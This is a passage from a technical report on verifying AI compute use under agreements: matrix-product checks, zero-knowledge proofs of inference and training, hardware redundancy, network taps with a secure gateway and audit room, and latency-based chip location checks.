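d × r_j + (the other entries of the row times the other entries of r) = 0.

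Whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of r_j satisfies this equation. If the verifier picks r_j at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and the verifier picks from all p values, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most 1/p. With a prime near 2 billion, one test is usually enough.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier detects the error. With r = (1, 0), the verifier would miss it, because the column containing the error is multiplied by 0.

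The verifier must pick r after it receives C, or keep r secret. A chip that knew r would be (1, 1) could return 44 and 49 in the second row, and the two errors would cancel. *Slalom* (2018) keeps r secret inside a TEE, which checks the results of a faster untrusted processor. Since a trained model's weights don't change, the TEE can do part of the test in advance and reuse r.

The saving depends on the shape of the matrices. *Maverick* (2026) notes that for a matrix times a single vector, the test takes about as much work as the multiplication. The test therefore helps with training, long prompts and large batches, but not when a model generates one token at a time for one user. The time saved on real chips is also less than the operation count suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a simple version of the test that processed ten random vectors one at a time. For matrices with at least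 16,384 rows, it took 3–12% as long as the multiplication, although it needs at most 0.2% as many operations. Processing the ten vectors together reduces the overhead.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results can differ slightly even when the chip is honest. The verifier has to accept small differences, and a chip could make many small errors within that tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) adapts the test to real numbers, but whether it catches an error depends on the error's size and the chip's precision. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets the tolerance from honest GPU runs. The host shouldn't be the only party measuring the tolerance, as with false-alarm rates for replay.

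### Interactive proofs and zero knowledge

Checking a whole computation takes a more general method, such as an interactive proof. The verifier asks random questions that a host with a false claim almost certainly can't answer consistently. Many proofs for AI use the sumcheck protocol, which lets the verifier check a claimed sum without adding up the terms itself.

Suppose the host claims that the four values of g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 10.

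1. The host adds up g over y only and sends the result, 8x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10: 1 + 9 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. Since 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, the host must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
3. The host sends g(5, y) = 11y + 15. The verifier checks that 15 + 26 = 41.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 92, and the verifier computes g(5, 7) itself and also gets 92.

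If the host had claimed 11, it would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as 9x + 1, which agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. For any other x, the host has to defend another false sum, and the verifier's calculation at the end will probably expose it. Real proofs work modulo a large prime, so the chosen x is very unlikely to be one where the false and true formulas agree.

The protocol saves the verifier no work on a sum of four terms, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds, and the verifier computes g at just one point. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum.

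*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two other building blocks. The host first commits to the model's weights and intermediate values so that it can't change them during the proof. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, such as exponentials, the host proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

To turn the exchange into a file that anyone can check later, the host derives each challenge from a hash of everything it has sent so far. A dishonest host could then try many false proofs in private, so each must have an extremely small chance of passing. A proof is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation and much quicker to check than the computation is to run.

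A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The host usually achieves this by adding random masks to its messages in a way that leaves the verifier's checks intact. Formally, the messages reveal nothing about the secret data if someone without it could produce messages that look the same, given the ability to choose the challenges in advance. This property matters for closed models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes proofs that lack it, and about 19,000 of them would reveal all of a model's weights.

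### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

The checker doesn't need to know what is inside the chip that produced a proof, so proofs also work against hardware trojans. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby and colleagues proposed having an advanced but untrusted factory make a fast chip and an older, trusted factory make a slow one. The fast chip computes each result and proves it, and the slow chip releases the result only if the proof is valid.

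This scheme saves energy only if the two chips together use less than a trusted chip would use to run everything. Suppose the trusted chip's older process uses 1,000 times as much energy per operation as the fast chip's, and a proof takes 200 times as much work as the computation. For a job that takes the fast chip 1 unit of energy, the trusted chip would use 1,000. Doing the job and proving it takes the fast chip 201 units, so the scheme saves energy if the checker uses less than 799. If the older process used only 100 times as much energy, the proof alone would take 200 units, while the trusted chip could do the whole job with 100.

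The scheme also suits only certain kinds of computation. The job must be large compared with its inputs and outputs, because the checker has to read them. It should consist mainly of additions and multiplications in a regular pattern, and any setup work has to be spread over many runs. Wahby and colleagues' design, Zebra, matched or beat a trusted chip on some computations of this kind.

### What proofs of AI work cost

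In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. An A100 at 40% utilisation would run the pass itself in about 0.4 seconds, so proving took nearly 2,000 times as long.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons for this overhead. AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime that can be 256 bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model required about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory allocations in total, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handled one layer at a time.

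Proofs became much faster in 2026. Solberg compares Sable with zkLLM and with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens | 2,048 | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| GPU | A100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
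| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Per parameter and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Sable covers every token of a reply, including any random sampling and the decision to stop, whereas a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows each prompt. Sable's 135-megabyte proof takes about 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

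Sable avoids the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The host has to serve this version to users, because the original model would often give different answers. In a test on Wikipedia text, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token at about 14% of positions. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.6 points lower on a set of mathematics problems.

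Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, so a host that proved everything would need dozens of GPUs for each one that served users. Proving a random sample is affordable at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token proof. Checking 300 random records, which would usually catch a host if 1% of its records were false, would cost about $19 and take one GPU under eight hours.

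Replaying those jobs would take far less computation, but the replay machine needs the model and the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, neither has to leave the host's computers. Cankaya still plans mainly to replay jobs in an isolated facility, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

Another option is to prove how well a finished model performs. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations that the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the model trained, but the proof gives no evidence of how much compute the training used.

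### Proving a training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to prove random parts of a training run. The developer, who is the host here, still keeps its model and data secret:

1. **Commit to the plan.** Before training, the host commits to the model's design, the training data, the initial weights and a limit on total compute. It then proves one training step on data that the auditor picks.
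2. **Record the run.** At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. **Choose a sample.** Once the record is fixed, the auditor picks a step, a set of values within it, and random entries to check.
4. **Rerun the step.** The host repeats the work on its own GPUs to recover the values.
5. **Prove the entries.** The host proves that they match the recorded hashes and follow from the committed plan. Each proof also updates a running total of operations and checks it against the limit.

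Unlike Sable, this method proves the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding. Freivalds's test isn't exact for floating-point numbers, so the auditor samples individual entries of each matrix product. A sample of 4,605 entries has about a 10^-20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the product's entries, but less than a 0.5% chance of catching an error that affects one in a million.

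Sampling greatly reduces the time and money needed for proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving every matrix product in one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years, while proving a sample from every layer would take seven hours and cost about $14,000. A suggested mix of about 10,600 checks, most covering much less than a step, would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training run.

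The larger overhead is in the training itself, which the proposal would slow by an estimated 2–10%. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give identical results on every run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured that slowdown at 1.6–8.2%, but only with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight H100s. The hashing overhead and proving speeds are estimates.

Nobody has built the complete system. The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving that backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, was computed correctly. Nobody has done this for a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

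The method doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites, which rules out much of current frontier training. It also assumes that the auditor can match the traffic on the cables to the values inside the GPUs, though there is no standard way to do this. A run of 10 million GPU-hours might also contain 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and an honest host could not prove a result that such an error had changed.

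Under a compute limit, the hashes and taps can expose several ways a host might understate a run. If the host secretly trained on twice the declared data, about half of its steps would use data outside the commitment, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding one. Extra steps would also create extra traffic between servers. But the taps don't capture traffic inside a server, so they could miss a separate job that fits on one server.

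### Several chips and a comparer

Redundancy avoids the overhead of a proof by having several chips do the same computation and a small trusted part compare their results. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee that holds even if one hostile factory makes all the chips.

The buyer first tests each chip on up to T random inputs, comparing its answers with those of a trusted implementation. Twelve copies then go into one device. For each new input, the trusted part sends it to some of the copies and stops the device if their answers differ. If T is large, either the device almost certainly detects the trojan or the share of wrong results is at most a small multiple of 1/T. With a billion tests per chip, that share is at most a few in a billion. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that two copies would be enough but haven't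 proved it.

Comparison alone can't bring this share to zero, because the factory can put the same trojan in every copy. If one input in 12 billion triggers the trojan, it has about a 37% chance of escaping detection even when the buyer tests all 12 copies on a billion inputs each. If it does escape, every copy in use will give the same wrong answer to that input, and the comparer will accept it.

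The paper compares this approach with two cryptographic ones:

| Approach | What the trusted part does | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Checks a proof of each result | Every result it releases is correct | The chip must produce proofs, and a trojan can stop it from giving any results |
| Secret sharing | Splits each input among three chips so that none can read it, then reassembles the result | All results are correct with high probability | It works for fewer than T/2 results |
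| Comparison of copies | Checks that the answers match | Nearly all results are correct | The chips must not carry information from one input to the next, and inputs must be independent |

A compute meter meets neither condition for comparing copies, because its count depends on everything that came before and the host chooses its inputs. A host that colluded with the factory could send the trigger as often as it liked. The guarantee also gives little protection against leaks, because a few wrong outputs may be enough to reveal a key.

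Using unconnected factories makes identical trojans less likely, but a shared design tool can undo much of the benefit. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%. If the suppliers also share a design tool that has a 5% chance of adding the same backdoor to every chip, that chance rises to about 5.1%. An accidental design error shared by all three chips has the same effect.

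A comparer could also stop accelerators that work correctly, because different chip models round differently. To avoid this, the chips would have to use integer arithmetic or add numbers in an agreed order. Redundancy is therefore easier for simple, exact tasks such as hashing. Cankaya suggests building each network tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains and comparing their hashes.

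TrustGuard, a 2019 design from Princeton, uses a small checker called the Sentry instead of full copies. The Sentry sits between an untrusted processor and its connections to the outside world. The processor sends it the result of each instruction, and the Sentry checks the instructions and releases only output that follows from correct execution of approved software. Because the Sentry already has the results, it can check many instructions in parallel and needs little of a fast processor's complicated machinery. The slowdown was less than 15%.

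The Sentry still repeats the arithmetic. This suits an ordinary processor, where much of the complexity lies in deciding what to run and when. But an accelerator consists largely of arithmetic units, so a small checker for one would need a shortcut such as Freivalds's test.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a stated computation on committed data gives a stated result. Neither the proof nor a matching replay shows which chips did the work or what else those chips did.

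For example, suppose a host proves that a model took 10^24 operations to train, on a cluster that could have done 10^25 in that time. The other 9 × 10^24 could be idle time, failed experiments or a second model.

A proof can also carry hidden information. Zero-knowledge proofs require random masks, and rigged proving software could choose masks that encode the host's secrets, as the signing devices described earlier could do with their signatures. The host should therefore run proving software that it has examined, on computers it trusts. The verifier can accept this because a valid proof is equally convincing whichever machine produced it.

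## Recording a data centre's traffic when neither side trusts the other's hardware

Neither a valid proof nor a matching replay shows what else a chip was doing. However, hidden work is usually of little use to the host until its results leave the data centre. A verifier that doesn't trust the chips can therefore cut them off from the outside world, except for a few monitored cables, and require the host to account for everything that crosses those cables.

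The basic tool is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment, and the German stock exchange uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. A compute agreement needs a tap that the host can't fool and that the verifier can't use to steal data.

### Where to put the taps

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares three kinds of traffic:

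| Traffic | What it contains | What taps could record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Commands, prompts and answers | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Between accelerators and storage | Training data and saved models | Probably hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between accelerators | Intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

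The outside connection is the cheapest to monitor because it carries the least data. A unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot might send 385,000 tokens a second. With about 250 bytes of packaging around each token, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. For 200,000 GPUs, it is about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya estimates that the monitoring hardware would cost $885,000 even if the real traffic were 100 times as large, compared with about $9.3 billion for the data centre.

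### A packet's trip through the gateway

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the Secure Gateway Device, which would monitor this outside connection. Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The request arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and sends it through the gateway to an accelerator. The answer comes back the same way in small packets. Each packet has a header containing addresses and other connection data, and a payload containing part of the answer.

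An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

1. **Random numbers.** Before the packet arrives, the host and the verifier have already made a stock of random numbers by joint coin flips. The gateway uses them in strict order, so neither side can pick a convenient one.
2. **Header.** A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely. It fills padding with zeros and replaces fields that must be unpredictable, such as a connection's starting number, with the joint random numbers. It also keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.
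3. **Timing.** The warden holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. It receives and re-sends the signal, so it also removes anything hidden in the light itself.
4. **Hash.** A separate processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets.
5. **Delivery.** Only the hash goes to the verifier, over its own optical fibre. On the way, a re-timer controlled by the host removes any message hidden in the timing of the hashes.

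Overwriting headers matters because a sender can hide data in small choices about their contents. For example, a sender that picks one of two port numbers for each connection and makes 1,000 connections a second can send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day.

The gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which are simple glass parts, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, so either side can watch a line without interfering with it.

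| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip devices | Each party relies on its own | Neither party can control the combined number |
| Active warden | Neither party | Both check that it used the right numbers |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The host receives a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Host | The verifier's hash processor receives a copy of the forwarded hashes and compares them with what it sent |
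| Splitters, isolators and cables | Both parties | Both can inspect them, because they contain no digital logic |

A hash can still reveal a short message. Chatbots often send one token per packet, and a model typically has only about 200,000 possible tokens. The gateway's hashes don't include the random string that normally protects a commitment, so the verifier could guess the token unless the packet also contains something unpredictable. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each packet or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

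The host has to keep the original data to answer later challenges. For 100,000 GPUs sending 200 million tokens a second, this would take at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, or €22.5 million in hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1% of the data centre's cost. Much of the data is repeated packaging that the host could reconstruct instead of storing.

### Checking the records in an isolated room

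The hashes fix the record of what crossed the boundary, but they don't show whether the work behind that traffic was allowed. Cankaya's system overview, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, describes how the parties could check a sample of the records without showing the data to the verifier.

The audit takes place in an isolated room inside the host's data centre, so confidential data never leave the building. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each has its own supply chain, hardware and software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

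1. The verifier picks hashes from the record and sends them into the room over a one-way link.
2. The host supplies the data behind those hashes, a list of the jobs they belong to, and the settings needed to rerun those jobs.
3. Each party's cluster checks that the data match the hashes and reassembles the packets into complete prompts and answers.
4. Each cluster reruns the jobs.
5. Each cluster checks whether the jobs were permitted, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
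6. The clusters compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The result goes to both parties through splitters and a re-timer, like the gateway's hashes. If there is no problem, it need contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The one-way link is a data diode. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. An optical isolator blocks light from travelling backwards, and the host can use splitters to check for signals going the wrong way.

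If the host can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If a rerun gives a different output, or the clusters disagree, the parties have to investigate. The verifier could also make its cluster disagree on purpose, to leak one bit of information each time, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on such faults.

The room needs stricter isolation than the rest of the data centre because programmable computers controlled by the verifier handle the host's model weights and customers' data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Elsewhere, a very slow leak from the accelerators to the host may be tolerable, because most AI results are large. The equipment might fit in three racks, which would make the room easier to guard. Putting a room in every data centre creates many places to protect, while sharing one between data centres means sending confidential data out of the building.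 Cankaya leaves open which option to choose and how to power the room securely.

Step 5 could also produce many false alarms. Comparing a model with an approved list is simple, but judging what a conversation was for requires software that makes mistakes, perhaps another AI model. Readers of the overview objected that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya accepts that the false-alarm rate must be low, but nobody has yet shown that such software can keep it low when the host is trying to fool it.

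### How much of the output remains unexplained

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a similar system that doesn't need an exact match. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the host has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The host has more room to hide other results in an output that is harder to predict.

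Information theory gives a way to measure this room. If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of p, the token contains log2(1/p) bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of 50% leaves one bit unexplained, while one with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.0145 bits.

The paper describes three ways to do the recomputation. The host can do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside an enclosure the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The first two need only one party's computers, whereas in Cankaya's audit room several parties' computers check one another.

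Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much a host could hide in a chatbot's answers if the verifier tolerated small differences. They started from the method of Rinberg and colleagues, which limited hidden information to under 0.5% of the maximum for one model. That model has 151,936 possible tokens, so one token can carry at most log2(151,936), or about 17 bits. Taking 0.5% of this gives 0.085 bits per token, which they rounded to 0.1. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

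200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

That is 40 megabits, or 5 megabytes, a second. At this rate, a one-terabyte model would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to send. Without any check on the answers, the same cluster could send it in about 20 minutes. The 2.3-day figure is for a worst case, in which every GPU is generating text at full speed and the host controls every answer. The earlier figure of 200 days, for the same 0.5% limit, was based on far less traffic.

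Exact replay would nearly close this channel, because the 0.1 bits remain only if the verifier has to accept small rounding differences. Cankaya's method reproduces inference bit for bit, so the verifier could reject any answer that doesn't match the replay exactly, as long as the rules also limit the host's choice of settings such as batch size.

The host could still replace a few answers entirely and hope the verifier doesn't check them. If it replaced 0.1% of its output with hidden data at 17 bits per token, it would need about 14 days to send a terabyte. But if the verifier made 3,000 exact checks a day, the host would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection on any one day, and almost no chance of escaping it for all 14.

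If exact replay isn't practical, the gateway could add a little noise when choosing each token, to mask the rounding differences. The accelerator would send the warden about 50 possible tokens with their scores, and the warden would choose one. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to add only microseconds per token, but they haven't tested it.

### Smaller leaks

The other known channels are much slower once the defences are in place:

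| Channel | Estimated limit | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second | Send a fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high without a defence | Have the warden set the order |
| Deliberate failures, in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | About 1,000 bits a day at normal failure rates | Look for unusual failure rates, or add false failures at random |
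| Data that nobody can recompute, such as chip temperatures | Depends on how much the rules allow | Limit such data and check the records |
| Radio, sound and power lines | Cankaya's target is under a few thousand bits a second | Shielding, filters and jamming |

At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take over 250 years to send, but a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. The gateway is therefore much better at preventing model theft than at blocking very short messages.

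The gateway also doesn't limit what comes in. Users' prompts can contain almost anything, so the host could hide instructions in them to start undeclared work. As Cankaya acknowledges, the gateway would block only the results, and that isn't enough if the host needs just a yes-or-no answer. Detecting such work requires other evidence, such as data from taps inside the data centre or a check on how busy the chips were.

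Replay can supply some of that evidence by accounting for the chips' time. But Baker and colleagues point out that a host could exaggerate how much computing its declared work took. For example, it could submit code containing useless calculations, skip them, and use the time for a hidden job. The verifier therefore has to check both whether the declared work's outputs are correct and whether it needed the claimed computing time.

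### What has been tested

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in a software simulation. Their Python program handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-GPU data centre they use as an example would send about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much.

Most of the parts exist in faster forms. Other researchers have built an active warden from a programmable network switch that can handle 100 gigabits a second, and commercial FPGAs can hash traffic fast enough. But Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into an FPGA's circuits, and nobody has built one yet. It is also unclear how the gateway should raise an alarm when the two sides' devices disagree, since a state might try to block or fake the alarm.

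The complete audit room and the verifier interlock are only designs. Exact replay has worked in tests of inference, but nobody has combined it with the gateway and the room in a working system. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months. It could use one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results. This would show whether the parts work together, but not whether guards could isolate a whole data centre.

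### Watching a training run

Most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, unlike a chatbot's answers, which have to leave it. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, producing far too much data to store. Cankaya therefore proposes that the verifier record random samples of this traffic, from links the host cannot predict.

Taps placed only between groups of accelerators could miss an entire training run, because the run could fit within one group. Some groups of Google's AI chips contain more than 9,000 accelerators. Within a rack, many accelerators communicate over copper cables, and a simple optical splitter can't copy those signals. Tapping copper requires either electronics that read and re-send the signal or changes to the switches. Cankaya expects either option to need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation.

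*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes protocols to verify that a data centre's work is compartmentalised, which the paper argues is naturally true of inference but impossible for frontier training. A chatbot can handle many conversations separately, but the chips in a large training run have to keep combining their results. The host could then show, without revealing what its chips were doing, that it wasn't training a frontier model.

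Training across several data centres would be harder still to monitor, because the verifier would have to secure the links between them. One reader of Cankaya's overview suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one monitored site to match those of data arriving at another. Cankaya replied that the amount of traffic would be a problem, but the verifier could sample it. He also expects larger data centres to reduce the need for training across sites. He proposes monitoring inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready.

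### Isolation, operating costs and undeclared sites

The gateway is useful only if the host has no other way to communicate with its chips. Cankaya's plan includes continuously monitoring everyone who enters the data centre and the equipment they touch. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals or sound, and inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment. The host might demand inspection teams with mixed backgrounds, so that no single group could use an inspection to steal its data.

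An attacker could practise on a copy of the system before trying the real one, but Cankaya argues that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once without being noticed. Existing standards for secure rooms aim to stop almost any leak, but some of the equipment, such as the best power-line filters, is largely handmade. Cankaya thinks cheaper, mass-produced defences could be enough because they only have to keep leaks slow. Nobody has yet demonstrated such defences for a whole AI data centre.

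**Running the system** could be a larger obstacle than the price of the taps. One reader argued that exact replay would force companies to control every part of their software and check it again after each update. This could slow legitimate work and push companies towards unmonitored chips. Cankaya noted that common inference software already gives exact matches and that developers themselves want repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdowns on only eight GPUs. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

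**Undeclared sites** are outside the system. Another reader objected that the system can't work if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but considers it more political than technical.

A hidden project might spread training across many small sites, each below the size that regulators would monitor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a study in which Robi Rahman found that less than $4 billion of hardware could train a model this way using more than 10^26 operations. That would be expensive but possible for a state, so Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and encouraging whistleblowers.

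The host could also combine monitored and hidden chips. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many practice answers, and the training software uses their scores to improve it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could produce the answers on the 95% of its compute that is under verification and update the model on the other 5%, at hidden sites. The developer would have to keep sending new versions of the model into the monitored data centre and practice answers out of it through the gateway. If it disguised those answers as the output of an approved model, exact replay could expose them.

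## Verifying where a chip is

A gateway monitors only the data centre around it, so a host could move declared chips to a building without a gateway. Location checks are meant to detect this. Most of the work on them comes from US export control, which has the narrower goal of finding out whether a chip sold to one country has ended up in another.

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia often imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers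 worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

### How delay limits distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back.
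3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against a register of chips.

Because the nonce is new each time, the host can't prepare an answer early.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. If the chip is d kilometres away, the signal has to travel 2d, which takes at least 2d/200 milliseconds. A round trip of t milliseconds therefore means that

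d ≤ 100t.

A reply after 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours, routers delay packets and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 500 km to the limit. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that no chip could sign faster. Instead, the verifier and the chip could agree on a secret session key beforehand. The chip would then answer each nonce with a short code computed from that key, which takes far less time than signing.

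Radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a host with its own microwave link could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A cautious verifier would use the 150 km figure, which raises the 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

### An example with three servers

Suppose a host says that its chip is in Kuala Lumpur. The verifier has servers in Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta, and the chip's replies take 12, 16 and 15 ms. If the signals travel no faster than light in fibre, the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore, 1,600 km of Bangkok and 1,500 km of Jakarta.

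| Possible site | Distance from Singapore (limit 1,200 km) | Distance from Bangkok (limit 1,600 km) | Distance from Jakarta (limit 1,500 km) | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 1,200 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| Singapore | 0 km | 1,400 km | 900 km | Yes |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 2,300 km | 0 km | No |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,100 km | 700 km | 1,900 km | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 1,700 km | 3,300 km | No |

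The Singapore reply alone would allow Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City, but the Bangkok reply rules out Jakarta, and the Jakarta reply rules out Ho Chi Minh City. These replies don't distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Singapore. With the stricter figure of 150 km per millisecond, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City become possible again. Shenzhen is still ruled out, because the Singapore reply puts the chip within 1,800 km of the server there.

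Suppose the reply to Singapore takes 40 ms. The chip could then be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The chip may have moved, or the network may be busy, and the verifier can't tell which from the delay. The verifier can repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to rule places out. If every reply is slow, the verifier has a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

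As a commentary in the Washington Examiner points out, an attacker can add delay but can't remove it, so interference only enlarges the area where the chip could be. This suits export control, because a chip in Shenzhen can't respond to a Singapore server quickly enough to pass as one in Kuala Lumpur.

The verifier needs servers close to the chips. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server in the city would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 ms, including the chip's processing time, to rule out the chip being in China. Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

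However, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two figures are compatible only if the verifier can mostly use servers that already exist. Renting them from cloud companies is cheap, but the verifier then has to trust those companies about where the servers are.

### Field tests

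In June 2026, the researchers who mapped GPU latency, as described earlier, tried to locate a rented B200. They used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. The measurements placed the server within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

This is good evidence that delay can locate an honest server far more precisely than export control requires. But the test covered only one machine, and its operator had no obvious reason to hide it. The test also measured the server's network connection without using a key inside the GPU, so a cheating host could have had another machine at the claimed site answer the pings. Transformer mentions an earlier demonstration that used H100s and landmark servers from Google's cloud. A trial with thousands of chips and a host trying to hide some of them would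 provide much stronger evidence.

A compute agreement may also need more precision than 44 km, since the host could move chips between two buildings in the same city. Showing that a chip is within 1 km requires the whole round trip to take no more than 10 microseconds. The timing device would have to be on the site or next to it, which would again require the guards and enclosures described earlier.

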